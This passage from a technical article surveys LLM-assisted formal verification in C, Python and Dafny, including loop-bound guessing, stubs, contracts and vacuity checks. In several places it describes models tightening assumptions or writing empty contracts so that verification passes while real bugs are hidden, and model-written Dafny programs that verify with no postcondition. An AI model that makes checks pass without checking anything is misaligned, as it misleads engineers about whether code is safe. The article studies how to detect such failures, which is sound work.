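    dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}
```

Before each pass, `passes` equals `i` and the loop condition ensures `i <= n`, so `passes` is at most `n + 1` after the increment. Because this argument uses an invariant, it covers every `n` for which `n + 1` fits in the integer type, without unrolling the loop. If a model proposed `n` as the bound instead, `n = 0` would be a counterexample, because the loop still makes one pass. When `n <= 10`, the correct bound is at most 11 passes.

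A proved bound also shows that the loop terminates, because the number of passes remaining under the bound falls with each pass. The bound can be loose for this purpose. `n + 100` proves termination just as well as `n + 1`, though unrolling the loop that far would waste a lot of solver time.

*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, presented at ICML 2026, describes LIFT, a guess-and-check system. A language model proposes an upper bound on how many times a loop can run, and a formal checker tests it. LIFT reports termination only when the check succeeds. If the proposed bound is too small or too hard to check, LIFT analyzes the failure and gives the model specific feedback for its next attempt.

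The system proved that 152 of 171 benchmark programs terminate. It found no proof for the other 19, but that is not evidence that they run forever.

Checking is even easier when the bound concerns only one execution. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, a system that tries to prove or refute that a compiler optimization preserves a program's behavior. To refute this, a language model proposes a counterexample with concrete inputs and a limit on loop iterations. Trivet accepts the counterexample only if the loop finishes within that limit on those inputs. It allows five attempts per optimization. If the limit is too small, Trivet rejects the counterexample, but this can't make a wrong optimization look proved.

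### Bounds from static analysis, and execution time

Static analysis can derive a loop bound directly from the code, without a model's guess. Čadek, Strejček and Trtík, in *Tighter Loop Bound Analysis* (2016), explain their method with a loop that starts with `i = 5`, adds 2 in each pass and continues while `i < x`. After κ passes, `i` equals 5 + 2κ. Another pass requires 5 + 2κ < x, or κ < (x − 5)/2. The loop therefore makes at most

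max{0, ⌈(x − 5)/2⌉}

passes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With `x = 10` this gives 3, and the loop does run with `i` at 5, 7 and 9.

The method keeps a separate counter for each path through the loop body. One example program scans an array of n elements and stops after finding three non-zero ones. Let κ₁ count the passes that find a non-zero element and κ₂ count the others. The loop continues only while κ₁ + κ₂ < n and κ₁ < 3. So the path for non-zero elements runs at most three times, however long the array is, while the whole loop can make up to n passes.

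Such a result gives an independent check on a model's number. If the analysis proves that a loop makes at most 11 passes, any bound that covers 11 is sufficient. If the model proposed 8, either the model is wrong or the analysis has overestimated, and an unwinding assertion may settle which. Overestimates are common. For the inner loop of bubble sort, a simple sorting method, Čadek and colleagues' tool derived a total of n(n − 1)/2 passes, while the other tools they compared gave n² or a constant multiple of it. These are all valid upper bounds, but for ten elements the first gives 45 passes and n² gives 100.

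Overestimating is safe because it doesn't leave out possible executions, as CBMC does when its bounds are too short. Debian's *goto-analyzer* manual page contrasts CBMC, which leaves out executions that are too long, with a static analyzer that over-approximates the program's behavior.

The guarantee still depends on how the analysis models the program. Čadek and colleagues treat integers as unbounded, as is usual in this field, so for `i <= n` their analysis would give a bound of n + 1 passes. But in C, if `n` is the largest value that `size_t` can hold, `i` wraps around to 0 after reaching it. The condition then never becomes false, and if the loop body did nothing harmful, the loop would run forever despite its finite bound. The limit `n <= 10` rules this out in the example, but a general-purpose tool would need to check for wraparound.

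Loop bounds also matter in execution-time analysis, which engineers use to show that critical code meets its deadline. Suppose each pass takes 2 milliseconds and a model gives a bound of 10 for a loop that can make 11 passes. The calculated worst case is 20 milliseconds and the real one is 22, so the analysis would wrongly show that the code meets a 21-millisecond deadline. A bound that is too large may wrongly suggest that the code misses its deadline, and a company may then redesign the system or buy faster hardware unnecessarily. If all unwinding assertions hold, they prove the maximum number of passes for the modeled inputs, which the CProver manual describes as a high-level worst-case execution time. Converting it to milliseconds still requires knowing how long each pass takes on the actual hardware.

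### How well people choose short bounds

Full unrolling often takes too much computation, so engineers work with bounds they know don't cover the whole loop. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, measured how well this works when people write the harnesses. They wrote 73 harnesses for four operating systems for small devices, FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. They put 89 known memory defects back into the code and checked which ones CBMC found.

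The harness writers followed a fixed procedure. They set every loop bound to 1, ran CBMC and checked the coverage report, which lists the lines that the analysis reached. They raised any bound that kept the analysis from reaching some code. They then refined the environment model until the only violations left were real bugs. The test was partly blind, because one researcher reintroduced the defects and the others wrote the harnesses knowing only which functions were affected. Knowing that each function contained a defect may have made the writers more persistent.

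| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found with the original harness | 66 |
| Found after raising loop bounds | 4 |
| Found after adding source files to the analysis | 3 |
| Found after allowing longer strings | 1 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

The harnesses also exposed 19 new defects. The median harness took 72 minutes to write, covered 185 lines of code and ran in 25 seconds.

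For the eight defects in the middle rows, the researchers went back to the functions because they knew that a defect was there and CBMC hadn't reported it. In ordinary use, all eight runs would have ended as false passes with a coverage report that looked complete.

Five of the eight defects needed a larger bound on a loop or a string to be found. Four of them copied a string into a fixed-size buffer, and the fifth accessed a fixed-size buffer in a loop. The procedure missed them because line coverage records whether a line ran, not how often. If a loop copies one character per pass into a ten-byte buffer, one pass is enough to cover the copying line, but it takes eleven to write past the end. The first pass gave full coverage, so the procedure did not require more.

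Coverage did expose another kind of mistake. Amusuo and colleagues compared eight of their harnesses with ones written by FreeRTOS engineers, and found that one of the engineers' harnesses, which fixed the packet length at an invalid value, reached only 10.76% of the code. Another reached 5.75%. Low coverage is a good reason to distrust a harness, although its bounds can still be wrong when coverage is high.

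They also recorded the bound each loop needed. The counts below include only the 92 loops for which the starting value was too small.

| What ends the loop | Loops | Needed 2 | Needed 3 | Largest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 33 | 9 | 12 | 65 |
| Length of the data | 13 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Length of a linked list | 18 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| String and memory functions | 21 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Other | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
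| **Total** | **92** | **40** | **18** | **65** |

58 loops, or 63%, needed a bound of 2 or 3. This is encouraging because small bounds take less computation to verify, but "needed" here mostly means needed for coverage. A loop over incoming data may run hundreds of times, and the table doesn't show that every defect would appear in the first three passes. The string and memory functions, which contained most of the bound-related defects, all needed bounds above 3. A model that has learned to propose small bounds would therefore be right about most of the loops in the table but wrong about those functions.

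### AutoSOUP's estimates

AutoSOUP, whose developers include several of the same researchers, adds a step for the defects that coverage misses. It starts with small bounds and first deals with code that the analysis doesn't reach. A model examines each gap and decides whether the cause is a loop bound that is too small, a missing build setting or an incomplete stub. In one FreeRTOS function, the unreached code came directly after a loop that could make five passes. The model proposed a bound of 6 to allow for those passes and the check that ends the loop. A script can test this kind of proposal well by checking whether the missing code becomes reachable.

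Next, for each loop that the analysis still cuts short, the model judges whether extra passes could cause a memory violation nearby. If so, it uses the buffer size, the loop condition and the distance between writes to estimate the smallest bound likely to expose the violation. In `process_record`, the buffer holds ten bytes and each pass writes one, so the violation should occur on the eleventh pass.

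A script then applies the estimate if the harness is still valid, the verification run finishes within its time budget and coverage does not fall. Amusuo and colleagues set the budget at 30 minutes per run. If a run with the larger bound exceeds the budget, AutoSOUP reports that bound but keeps the old one.

These tests do not show that the estimate is large enough. If the model had miscounted and proposed 3 instead of 11 for `process_record`, coverage would stay the same, since the first pass already reaches the write. The run would also finish sooner, which makes it easier to meet the time limit. The script would therefore accept either number. The only basis for choosing 11 is the model's arithmetic, which no tool checks.

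A correct estimate for one violation can still be too low to expose others. If the same loop incremented an 8-bit counter, the counter would wrap around only on pass 256, long after the last pass needed for the buffer check. An unwinding assertion would show that the loop can continue past the bound, but not whether the remaining passes contain a defect.

A loop bound based on the size of the buffer can also be too low. CBMC reports an out-of-bounds write only when the write leaves the whole allocated object. If a ten-byte field sits at the start of a 64-byte structure, writing an eleventh byte overwrites the next field, but CBMC reports nothing until the sixty-fifth. AutoSOUP calculates the bound from the size of the field, so the run ends before CBMC can detect the error. In AutoSOUP's test on 60 known vulnerabilities, this mismatch hid two in one configuration and four in another. Other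 bounds that were too low hid one and three, respectively.

Sometimes the small bounds are well chosen. For a FreeRTOS function that reads through the options in a network packet, AutoSOUP kept the loop bound at 2, whereas FreeRTOS's engineers had used 41. Amusuo and colleagues found no memory access in or after the loop that depended on further passes, so the extra unrolling seems to have added only work. For another function, AutoSOUP left six of eight loops at 2 and set the bound for a memory comparison loop to 7, because it compares six-byte network addresses. The engineers' harness reached only two loops and gave both a bound of 4.

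Choosing each bound separately also avoids the slowdown from using a large bound for every loop. Seeker, an earlier tool in the comparison, used a bound of 20 for every loop and timed out on 23 of 57 functions, although its weaker environment models contributed to the timeouts. A bound of 20 would also be too small for a string copy that needs 65.

Amusuo and colleagues suggest using loop invariants instead of unrolling for defects that appear only after more iterations than the budget allows. *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking* (Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, in which a theorem prover checks the language model's invariants before they replace the loop.

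## Checking assumptions about callers and called functions

Assumptions about callers and called functions are harder to check than loop bounds because they describe code that the analysis leaves out. An unwinding assertion can expose a loop bound that is too low because the loop is part of the analysis.

### Two stubs for one function

Amusuo and colleagues give two stubs for `get_record_count`. Both return an arbitrary number and differ only in the assumption:

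```c
__CPROVER_assume(r < 10);     /* stub A */
__CPROVER_assume(r <= 10);    /* stub B */
```

With stub A, the faulty loop stops after `dst[9]` and CBMC reports success. Stub B allows `n = 10`, and CBMC reports the write to `dst[10]`.

The successful run shows no sign that stub A is wrong. With a large enough bound, the unwinding assertion holds, the analysis reaches every line of `process_record`, and many values satisfy the assumption. To find the error, someone has to look at the real `get_record_count`, which can return 10.

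### Loose and tight assumptions

Loose assumptions cause false alarms, and tight ones can cause false passes. False passes are harder to notice because, unlike alarms, they don't prompt anyone to investigate.

Checking these assumptions matters when an engineer asks a model to get rid of an alarm. Every counterexample starts from particular inputs and return values, so the model can always remove it by assuming that those values never occur. Replacing stub B with stub A does this. The loop is safe when `n` is at most 9, so the new assumption describes the faulty function correctly and is wrong only about what the function will receive.

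Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, measured how many real bugs disappear this way. Their system, EVIDENT, starts from warnings that other tools have raised about Android kernel drivers. A model writes a harness for each warning, and Eva, a static analyzer for C, determines whether the error can occur in that harness. The test set had 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. With GPT-5.5 writing the harnesses, the results depended heavily on who chose the input values:

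| Input values in the harness | Real bugs hidden | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 9 of 40 | 116 of 160 |
| Full range of each input's C type | 1 of 40 | 99 of 160 |
| Full range, and the harness must pass validation | 0 of 40 | 102 of 160 |

Ranges that were too narrow caused eight of the nine losses in the first row. A bug in a sound driver shows how a sensible-looking range can do this:

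```c
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;      /* value is a 64-bit long */
int n = value;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];             /* items has 16 elements */
```

The loop is safe when `value` is between 0 and 16, and a model could reasonably assume that it is. But an attacker controls `value` and can make it negative. A value of −(2³² − 17) passes the test because it is below 16. The conversion to a 32-bit `int` then keeps only the low 32 bits, which makes `n` 17, and the loop writes to `items[16]`, one element past the end.

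Giving a variable its full range did not fully solve the problem, because a harness can narrow that range afterward. In one case, the model gave an index its full range and then wrote a line that returned early if the index was too large. EVIDENT detects this by comparing the possible values just after initialization with those just before the driver code starts.

The stricter method left 58 false alarms. Li, Zhou and colleagues traced nine to checks that the real callers make but the harness omitted, and 21 to incomplete models of called functions. Another 22 came from Eva's limited precision, and some had more than one cause. This number of false alarms seems acceptable for a method that missed none of the 40 bugs, although someone still has to read all 58 warnings.

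People also write overly restrictive harnesses. In their mostly human-written collection, Kolyakov and colleagues found eight harnesses that passed verification despite incorrect conditions on the inputs, some of which excluded ordinary cases.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A tight assumption does no harm if someone proves that it holds. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a verifier checks a function under certain assumptions and then checks that the surrounding code satisfies them. An assumption made inside a function thus becomes an obligation on every caller. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, illustrate this in Python. The example below is a variation on theirs:

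```python
def double(n: int) -> int:
    '''pre: n >= 0'''
    return 2 * n

def double_rest(total: int) -> int:
    '''post: True'''
    return double(total - 10)
```

CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a function's specification, finds nothing wrong with `double`. It reports a failure in `double_rest`, which would pass −5 to a function that requires a number of at least 0 when `total` is 5.

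For C, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, describe the method in terms of contracts. A contract C consists of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the memory locations that the function may change. The verifier can do two things with it:

- **Enforce it.** The verifier analyzes the real function, assuming the precondition. It proves the postcondition and proves that nothing outside the list changes.
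- **Replace calls with it.** At each call, the verifier proves the precondition, gives the listed locations arbitrary values and assumes the postcondition.

Let ⟦f⟧ be the set of input-output pairs that the function can produce, and ⟦C⟧ the set that its contract allows. Enforcement proves that ⟦f⟧ ⊆ ⟦C⟧, so anything the verifier proves about a caller for every pair in ⟦C⟧ also holds when the caller uses the real function. Replacement can cause false alarms, because the contract may allow a result that the function never returns.

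A plain stub is in effect a contract that nobody has enforced. Enforcing stub A's assumption as the postcondition `r < 10` would fail, because the real `get_record_count` can return 10. Enforcing stub B's postcondition, `r <= 10`, would succeed.

The same check works for assumptions about callers. Suppose a model removes the alarm by giving the harness an 11-byte buffer. The faulty `process_record` then passes verification, but only under the precondition that `dst` has at least 11 writable bytes. The real caller supplies 10, so the precondition check fails at that call.

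Most errors in a contract reveal themselves at some point:

| Error in the contract | Where it shows up |
|---|---|
| Precondition too weak | counterexample inside the function |
| Precondition too strong | failure at a call, if the verifier analyzes the caller |
| Postcondition too strong | counterexample inside the function |
| Postcondition too weak | nowhere in the function, but perhaps as false alarms in its callers |

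Granberry and colleagues point out that a weak postcondition produces no warning. If a model writes one that requires too little of a function, the verifier has less to check and can miss a wrong result.

A contract does not have to describe everything a function does. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that trims a box, whose old version did not reduce the height. The function's caller reads only the width, so a contract that fixes the width and leaves the height open is enough to show that correcting the height does not affect the caller. In their system, a model proposes contracts, and the verifier uses only those it has enforced against the old version of the function. They also tried to make these contracts tighter than the caller needed. For the three models tested, the tighter version was equivalent for 18 of 20, 13 of 15 and 14 of 18 functions they could compare.

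### AutoSOUP's comparison with real callers

AutoSOUP starts with loose assumptions and tightens them one alarm at a time. At first, numbers can have any value and pointers lead to valid objects with arbitrary contents. Under these conditions, CBMC verifies on average about 413 of the 580 safety properties in a harness. AutoSOUP then handles each violation as follows:

1. **Infer a precondition.** The model reads the counterexample, traces the bad value back to an input or a stub, and proposes a condition that would prevent the violation. A script accepts the condition if the violation disappears, the harness remains valid, the run finishes, and neither coverage nor the number of checked properties falls.
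2. **Compare it with the real program.** A script looks up the known calls to the function and the real code behind each stub. For each one, the model works out what must be true on that path and whether this implies the precondition.
3. **Weaken, record or report.** If a real path breaks the precondition without causing the violation, the model weakens the precondition and compares it again. If every path satisfies the precondition, AutoSOUP records it as an assumption in the harness. If a path breaks it and causes the violation, AutoSOUP reports a bug.

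Suppose the model responds to the overflow in `process_record` by proposing the precondition `n <= 5`. The real `get_record_count` can return 10, which violates this precondition and causes an overflow, so AutoSOUP reports a bug. If the function returned at most 7 instead, some of its results would violate the precondition without causing an overflow. The model would then weaken the condition to `n <= 7`, and AutoSOUP would record the weaker condition.

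Scripts control the order of the steps, find the calls and rerun CBMC. The model decides what precondition to propose, what holds on each path, whether that implies the precondition, and how to weaken it. The model's reasoning is the weakest part of the process because no solver checks the implication. If the model misread `get_record_count` and concluded that it returns at most 9, AutoSOUP would record `n <= 9` and the faulty loop would pass. The script's tests would not catch the mistake, since the assumption removes the violation and leaves coverage unchanged.

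The assumptions are at least written down where an engineer can read them, and most are short. In 20 harnesses for FreeRTOS, 62 of the 141 conditions on variables only required a pointer not to be null, and 70 compared a variable with a constant. Comparing the assumptions with callers also seems to help. On 60 known vulnerabilities, wrong environment models caused AutoSOUP to miss two in its narrower configuration and none in its wider one, while a general coding agent without this procedure missed 14 for the same reason.

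### BMC-Agent and the four-byte read

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, use a solver for the comparison that AutoSOUP leaves to the model. They first described their system, BMC-Agent, in May 2026 and later revised the paper. Their main example is a function that assembles a number from four bytes. An equivalent version looks like this:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
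    uint32_t low  = p[0] | (p[1] << 8);
    uint32_t high = p[2] | (p[3] << 8);
    return low | (high << 16);
}
```

The function is safe if `p` points to at least four readable bytes, but it does not check this. It relies on callers such as the one below, shown here in shortened form:

```c
if (len < 8) return 0;
uint32_t count = read_u32(buf + 4);
if (8 + (uint64_t)count * 4 > len) return 0;
for (uint32_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
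    sum += read_u32(buf + 8 + (uint64_t)i * 4);
```

The model first proposes the precondition `p != NULL`. CBMC finds a counterexample in which `p` is not null but points to fewer than four bytes, so reading `p[3]` goes out of bounds. BMC-Agent finds no caller in the program that passes such a pointer, and the model tightens the precondition to `valid_range(p, 0, 4)`, which means four bytes starting at `p` are readable.

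The callers now have to satisfy this condition. In the code above, the first call reads bytes 4 to 7, which is safe because `len` is at least 8. The call in the loop reads up to position 8 + 4`i` + 3. Since `i` is at most `count - 1`, that position is at most 4 × `count` + 7. The check before the loop ensures that 8 + 4 × `count` is at most `len`, so the read stays inside the buffer. Both arguments assume that `buf` has `len` readable bytes, which the next caller up must ensure.

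BMC-Agent has a model draft a contract for every function before the first verification run, starting with functions that others call. The model sees the function's code and a limited number of calls to it. The calls show what callers check beforehand and how they use the result, which helps because a contract based only on the code could treat a bug as intended behavior. If the code and the calls conflict, the model notes this and can look at more code.

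A model also chooses the loop bounds, the optional checks and which called functions to include with their real code. A script then turns the contract into a harness, so the model cannot add extra assumptions to the harness code.

### Replaying counterexamples with real code

BMC-Agent does not immediately report a counterexample as a bug. It first tries to reproduce it under increasingly realistic conditions:

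1. It replaces the stubs with the real functions, fixes the inputs at the values in the counterexample and runs the verifier again. If the corrected `process_record` failed only because a loose stub returned 11, the failure would disappear here.
2. It asks a solver whether each caller can supply those inputs, and then whether that caller's own callers can supply what it needs. The query asserts that the arguments never match the counterexample, so a violation of this assertion shows that they can.
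3. A model writes a program that starts from the highest function in the chain, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it. A crash counts only if it happens during or after the call to the function under test, which rules out crashes in the set-up code.
4. Fixed rules reject known kinds of artificial failure, and a model judges whether the remaining ones could happen in the deployed system.

The solver checks each link in the call chain separately. A caller might be able to pass the bad value, and its own caller might be able to call it, but never under the same conditions. A successful run in the third step rules out this conflict because a single execution goes through the whole chain.

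### Admissible refinements

When BMC-Agent rejects a counterexample, the model can propose a new clause to exclude it. The clause is either an addition Δ to the precondition of the function f under test or an addition Γ to the postcondition of a stubbed function g. Sun and colleagues observe that the disappearance of the counterexample reveals nothing about whether the clause is right. They call the refinement admissible if it meets four conditions:

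- **Effective:** the new contract excludes the rejected counterexample.
- **Satisfiable:** the new contract still allows at least one starting state of f, or at least one result of g.
- **Non-deleting:** if the clause removes any other counterexamples, validation has rejected those as well.
- **Justified:** no observed caller reaches f in a state that breaks Δ. For Γ, no execution of g that starts from a state meeting its precondition breaks Γ.

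The four-byte precondition is justified because the callers check the length first. Stub A's clause, `r < 10`, is effective and satisfiable but not justified, because the real `get_record_count` can return 10.

Sun and colleagues call a counterexample realizable if an observed caller can supply its starting state and the real called functions can produce its return values. They prove that an admissible refinement keeps every realizable counterexample and removes others only if validation has rejected them.

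The proof shows that any realizable counterexample satisfies the new clause. If the clause is Δ, the starting state comes from an observed caller, and a justified Δ holds in every such state. If the clause is Γ, the return value comes from the real g after a call that met its precondition, and a justified Γ holds for every such value. The counterexample also satisfied the old contract, and nothing else in the query has changed, so the verifier can still find it and it still violates the same property. The second half of the lemma follows from the non-deleting condition.

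BMC-Agent enforces only part of this definition:

| Condition | What BMC-Agent does |
|---|---|
| Effective | ensures it by the way it builds the clause |
| Satisfiable | can test it with a probe for contradictory assumptions |
| Non-deleting | leaves it open |
| Justified | has a solver check the clause at the observed calls, or when the called function returns |

The non-deleting condition is impractical to enforce because it also covers counterexamples that the verifier never listed. The first half of the lemma depends only on justification, so realizable counterexamples are still kept without that condition. A counterexample can be removed unexamined only if no observed caller can supply it or the real called functions cannot produce it. Such counterexamples are harmless in a self-contained program, but an outside caller of a library might supply inputs that the observed callers cannot.

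Sun and colleagues describe the tool's check as an approximation of their definition. It uses a bounded model checker, so it could miss a caller that breaks the clause only after many loop iterations.

### What BMC-Agent found

The most detailed results come from VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines that its developer wrote with substantial help from language models. BMC-Agent analyzed 600 functions and produced 3,670 counterexamples, which it merged into 785 groups. It passed 161 function-property pairs to the final audit and reported 43 candidate bugs. Sun and colleagues confirmed 21 of them by reading the source code. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, reported 120 candidates on the same code, and Sun and colleagues confirmed 20 of those.

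Of 611 refinement iterations, 95 ended in rejection, or about one in six. A system that accepted any clause removing the counterexample would have kept all 95. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the clauses that BMC-Agent accepted were wrong.

They also removed parts of the system and ran it again on 47 functions:

| Version | Candidates | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26 | 11 |
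| Without running counterexamples as programs | 18 | 7 |
| Without the final realism audit | 11 | 1 |
| With fixed verifier settings | 6 | 2 |

Removing a filter would normally produce more candidates, but here it produced fewer. Sun and colleagues explain the drop for the realism audit by noting that the audit also provides the information the model uses to repair contracts. The comparison somewhat favors the full system, because a bug counted as confirmed only if BMC-Agent had already found it in the main experiment. None of the versions removed the check on refinements, so the experiment does not show how many bugs would be lost without it.

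A test on 29 Linux driver programs, each with an error known to be reachable, gives some evidence about false passes. BMC-Agent found the error in 18 programs and gave no answer for the other 11, so it did not wrongly declare any of them safe. CBMC alone found the error in 10. By November 23, 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of 42 fixes based on BMC-Agent's findings.

### Public functions and unseen callers

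The lemma covers only calls from the observed callers. Other programs can call `read_u32` directly, and passing it a three-byte buffer causes an out-of-bounds read. Sun and colleagues report that language models often write code in which every caller in the project checks the length but the public function does not.

Whether a missing check counts as a bug depends on the function's contract with its callers. In RIOT, for example, a function could copy an overlong string past the end of a buffer. AutoSOUP's model traced the string back to a public function, `nanocoap_sock_post`, and found no length check there, so AutoSOUP reported a bug. Maintainers do not always agree. Of the 20 new vulnerabilities that Amusuo and colleagues confirmed with AutoSOUP, the maintainers fixed four without issuing a security identifier, because they thought an attacker would first have to take over the application.

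*HarnessLLM* describes using the project's own tests as another source of information about callers. A model extracted 294 ways of calling functions from 494 tests, with 94.66% precision, and replaced the fixed values in them with arbitrary ones. The model builds complicated arguments with the constructors a real caller would use, which avoids many impossible inputs. But if no test calls a function in a particular way, the harnesses will not cover that use either.

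Models also invent code to get a harness to compile. *HarnessLLM* checks each draft for made-up types and functions and sends drafts that contain them back for correction. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports the same problem in harnesses for fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs). For a function in the Bind9 name server, a model invented an initialization function, `create_buffer_mock`, instead of using the real one. Adding a check for fakes raised the number of genuine harnesses GPT-5 mini produced from 46 to 49, because the model had to keep trying.

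### Indirect calls, missing code and hardware

A tool can miss callers even inside one project, because C programs often call functions through pointers and static analysis cannot always tell which function a pointer refers to. Amusuo and colleagues list this as a limitation of AutoSOUP. If AutoSOUP misses the only call that breaks a precondition, the precondition appears to hold everywhere and AutoSOUP records it. BMC-Agent's justification check can miss such a call too, because it covers only observed callers.

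A harness can also set such a pointer incorrectly. In one of EVIDENT's harnesses, the model left the pointer to a driver's transfer function empty. The driver took a fallback route, and the analysis still reached the suspicious operation, so the harness seemed to work. EVIDENT caught the mistake because the analysis had skipped one point on the original warning's path but reached a later one.

A verifier cannot enforce a contract on a called function when its source code is unavailable. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a system that compares program runs to find library functions that its analysis cannot follow. A model writes a Python stub to replace the function, and the system repeats the comparison with the stub. This is a useful test of the stub against real behavior, but it covers only the runs compared.

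Databases cause a similar difficulty for web applications. In Granberry and colleagues' system, a model writes deliberately loose stubs, which return any row that satisfies the constraints the model finds in the project's code. CrossHair could run 81% of 5,406 functions with the stubs and 4.5% without them. It found violations in 39.1% of the functions, but most of the violations were false alarms. Another model reviews each violation, and the system then tries to reproduce the plausible ones in the unmodified application. This confirmed 221 bugs that CrossHair had found.

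Loose stubs are workable for finding bugs when failures can be reproduced, and sometimes even tight stubs are justified. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes stubs that return an arbitrary value if that value affects the path to a suspected bug, and a fixed default otherwise. The fixed default leaves out real executions, which is acceptable when searching for one reproducible crash. In a safety proof, the same stub could hide a defect, and a successful proof provides no failing execution to reproduce.

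Assumptions about hardware are even harder to check, because there may be no code to compare them with. BMC-Agent runs its counterexamples on an ordinary computer and controls only part of the system's state, so it can miss bugs that appear only on the real device. It also relies on a model to judge whether a hardware state is impossible. AutoSOUP excludes programs in which threads share memory and may interfere with each other, and it missed one known vulnerability because CBMC does not model timer behavior.

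## Detecting verification that succeeds because nothing was checked

A stub that is slightly too tight removes a few executions from the analysis. If the assumptions are tight enough, no execution remains, and the verifier then reports success for any property. This harness "proves" that 1 equals 2:

```c
size_t n = nondet_size_t();
__CPROVER_assume(n > 10 && n < 5);
assert(1 == 2);
```

No number is both above 10 and below 5, so no execution reaches the last line and CBMC finds no counterexample. The success is vacuous because there was no relevant case to check.

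Contradictory assumptions are one common cause. Another is an assertion that no execution reaches, for example because a short loop bound cuts off every run before it. The third is an implication whose condition is never true. For example, `assert(!(n > 10) || dst[0] == 0)` requires `dst[0]` to be 0 whenever `n` is above 10. If the harness limits `n` to at most 10, the assertion holds whatever `dst[0]` contains.

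Contradictory assumptions are easy to overlook when they are in different places. A model that removes alarms one at a time could add `n < 5` to the harness and, several alarms later, a conflicting condition to a stub. Delmas and colleagues advise reviewing assumptions as carefully as the code. Some tools don't warn about contradictions by default. Certora's *Vacuity* shows a rule that requires both `x > y` and `y > x` and then asserts `false`. Certora's verifier marks this rule as verified unless the user turns on an extra check.

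*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives a subtler example in Dafny. A function `Find`, which has no code yet, has a contract that guarantees an index strictly between `beg` and `end` where the list holds the wanted value. A caller then searches the list [42, 43] for 47 between positions 0 and 1. Dafny assumes the contract holds, but no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so Dafny can prove anything after the call, including that the list contains 45. A suitable search of a longer list can satisfy the contract, so testing the contract alone would miss the problem, which appears only at this call.

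### Origins in hardware verification

Engineers who verified chip designs studied vacuity in the 1990s. A typical property is that every request eventually receives a grant, and a design that never sends a request satisfies it vacuously. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh worked on the problem at IBM and published *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). In their experience, about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the environment model. They proposed that when a property passes, the verifier should also produce an "interesting witness", an execution in which the property holds for a non-trivial reason.

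Kupferman and Vardi gave a more general definition in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). A system M satisfies a formula φ vacuously if φ has a part ψ that makes no difference:

M ⊨ φ[ψ ← ξ] for every formula ξ

Here φ[ψ ← ξ] is φ with ξ in place of ψ. For an occurrence of ψ, it is enough to substitute whichever of "true" and "false" makes φ harder to satisfy, rather than trying every ξ. In the request example, replacing "receives a grant" with "false" gives a formula that holds only if no request ever occurs.

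The same substitution works on the C assertion above. Replacing `dst[0] == 0` with `0` leaves `assert(!(n > 10))`. If this assertion also passes, `n > 10` is never true, so the original assertion never checked `dst[0] == 0`.

Not every vacuous result is a mistake. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which users did not consider every vacuity found in real projects a problem.

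### Asserting false

The simplest test for contradictory assumptions is to add an assertion that should fail:

1. Put `assert(false)` after the last assumption and run the verifier.
2. If the run succeeds, no execution reaches that point. Move the assertion to earlier lines until it fails, which locates the obstacle.
3. If the run fails, read the counterexample. It is an input that satisfies every assumption so far.
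4. Repeat the test just before each real assertion, because a stub called in between may add assumptions of its own.

In bounded model checking, this has the solver look for an input that satisfies all the assumptions. The verifier normally searches for an execution τ with E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ). When P is `false`, ¬P(τ) is always true and only E(τ) remains, so any execution allowed by the bound and the environment model satisfies the query. The second step is needed because a success may also come from a short loop bound or dead code.

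Some tools run the test automatically. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a check that ignores the user's assertions and tests whether any execution reaches the end of the rule. It flags, for example, a rule that requires both `x > 2` and `x < 1`. Charalambous and colleagues apply a similar check to the contracts that a model proposes. Without it, any function would pass verification against a contract with an impossible precondition. For theorem proofs, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes replacing the goal with an opaque statement and testing whether the proof still compiles.

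The result is less clear-cut in deductive verifiers such as Dafny, because the solver may fail to prove `false` when the problem is too hard, even if the assumptions conflict. Dafny also assumes that each assertion holds in the code after it. Everything after an `assert false` is then vacuous, so each probe needs a separate run.

### Counting the checks

Another test compares the number of properties before and after a change. AutoSOUP rejects a new precondition if the number of checked properties falls. This catches a model that deletes an assertion or disables a group of checks, but misses contradictory assumptions. In the three-line harness, CBMC still lists one property and reports that it holds. Counts can also change for harmless reasons. CBMC's manual page lists an option, `--retain-trivial-checks`, that includes trivially true checks. Using it makes two runs easier to compare.

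Counting postconditions in model-written Dafny programs can reveal vacuous verification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier system that has a model write a program in Dafny and then translates the program to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. On two other benchmarks, that share was 90.4% and 89.4%.

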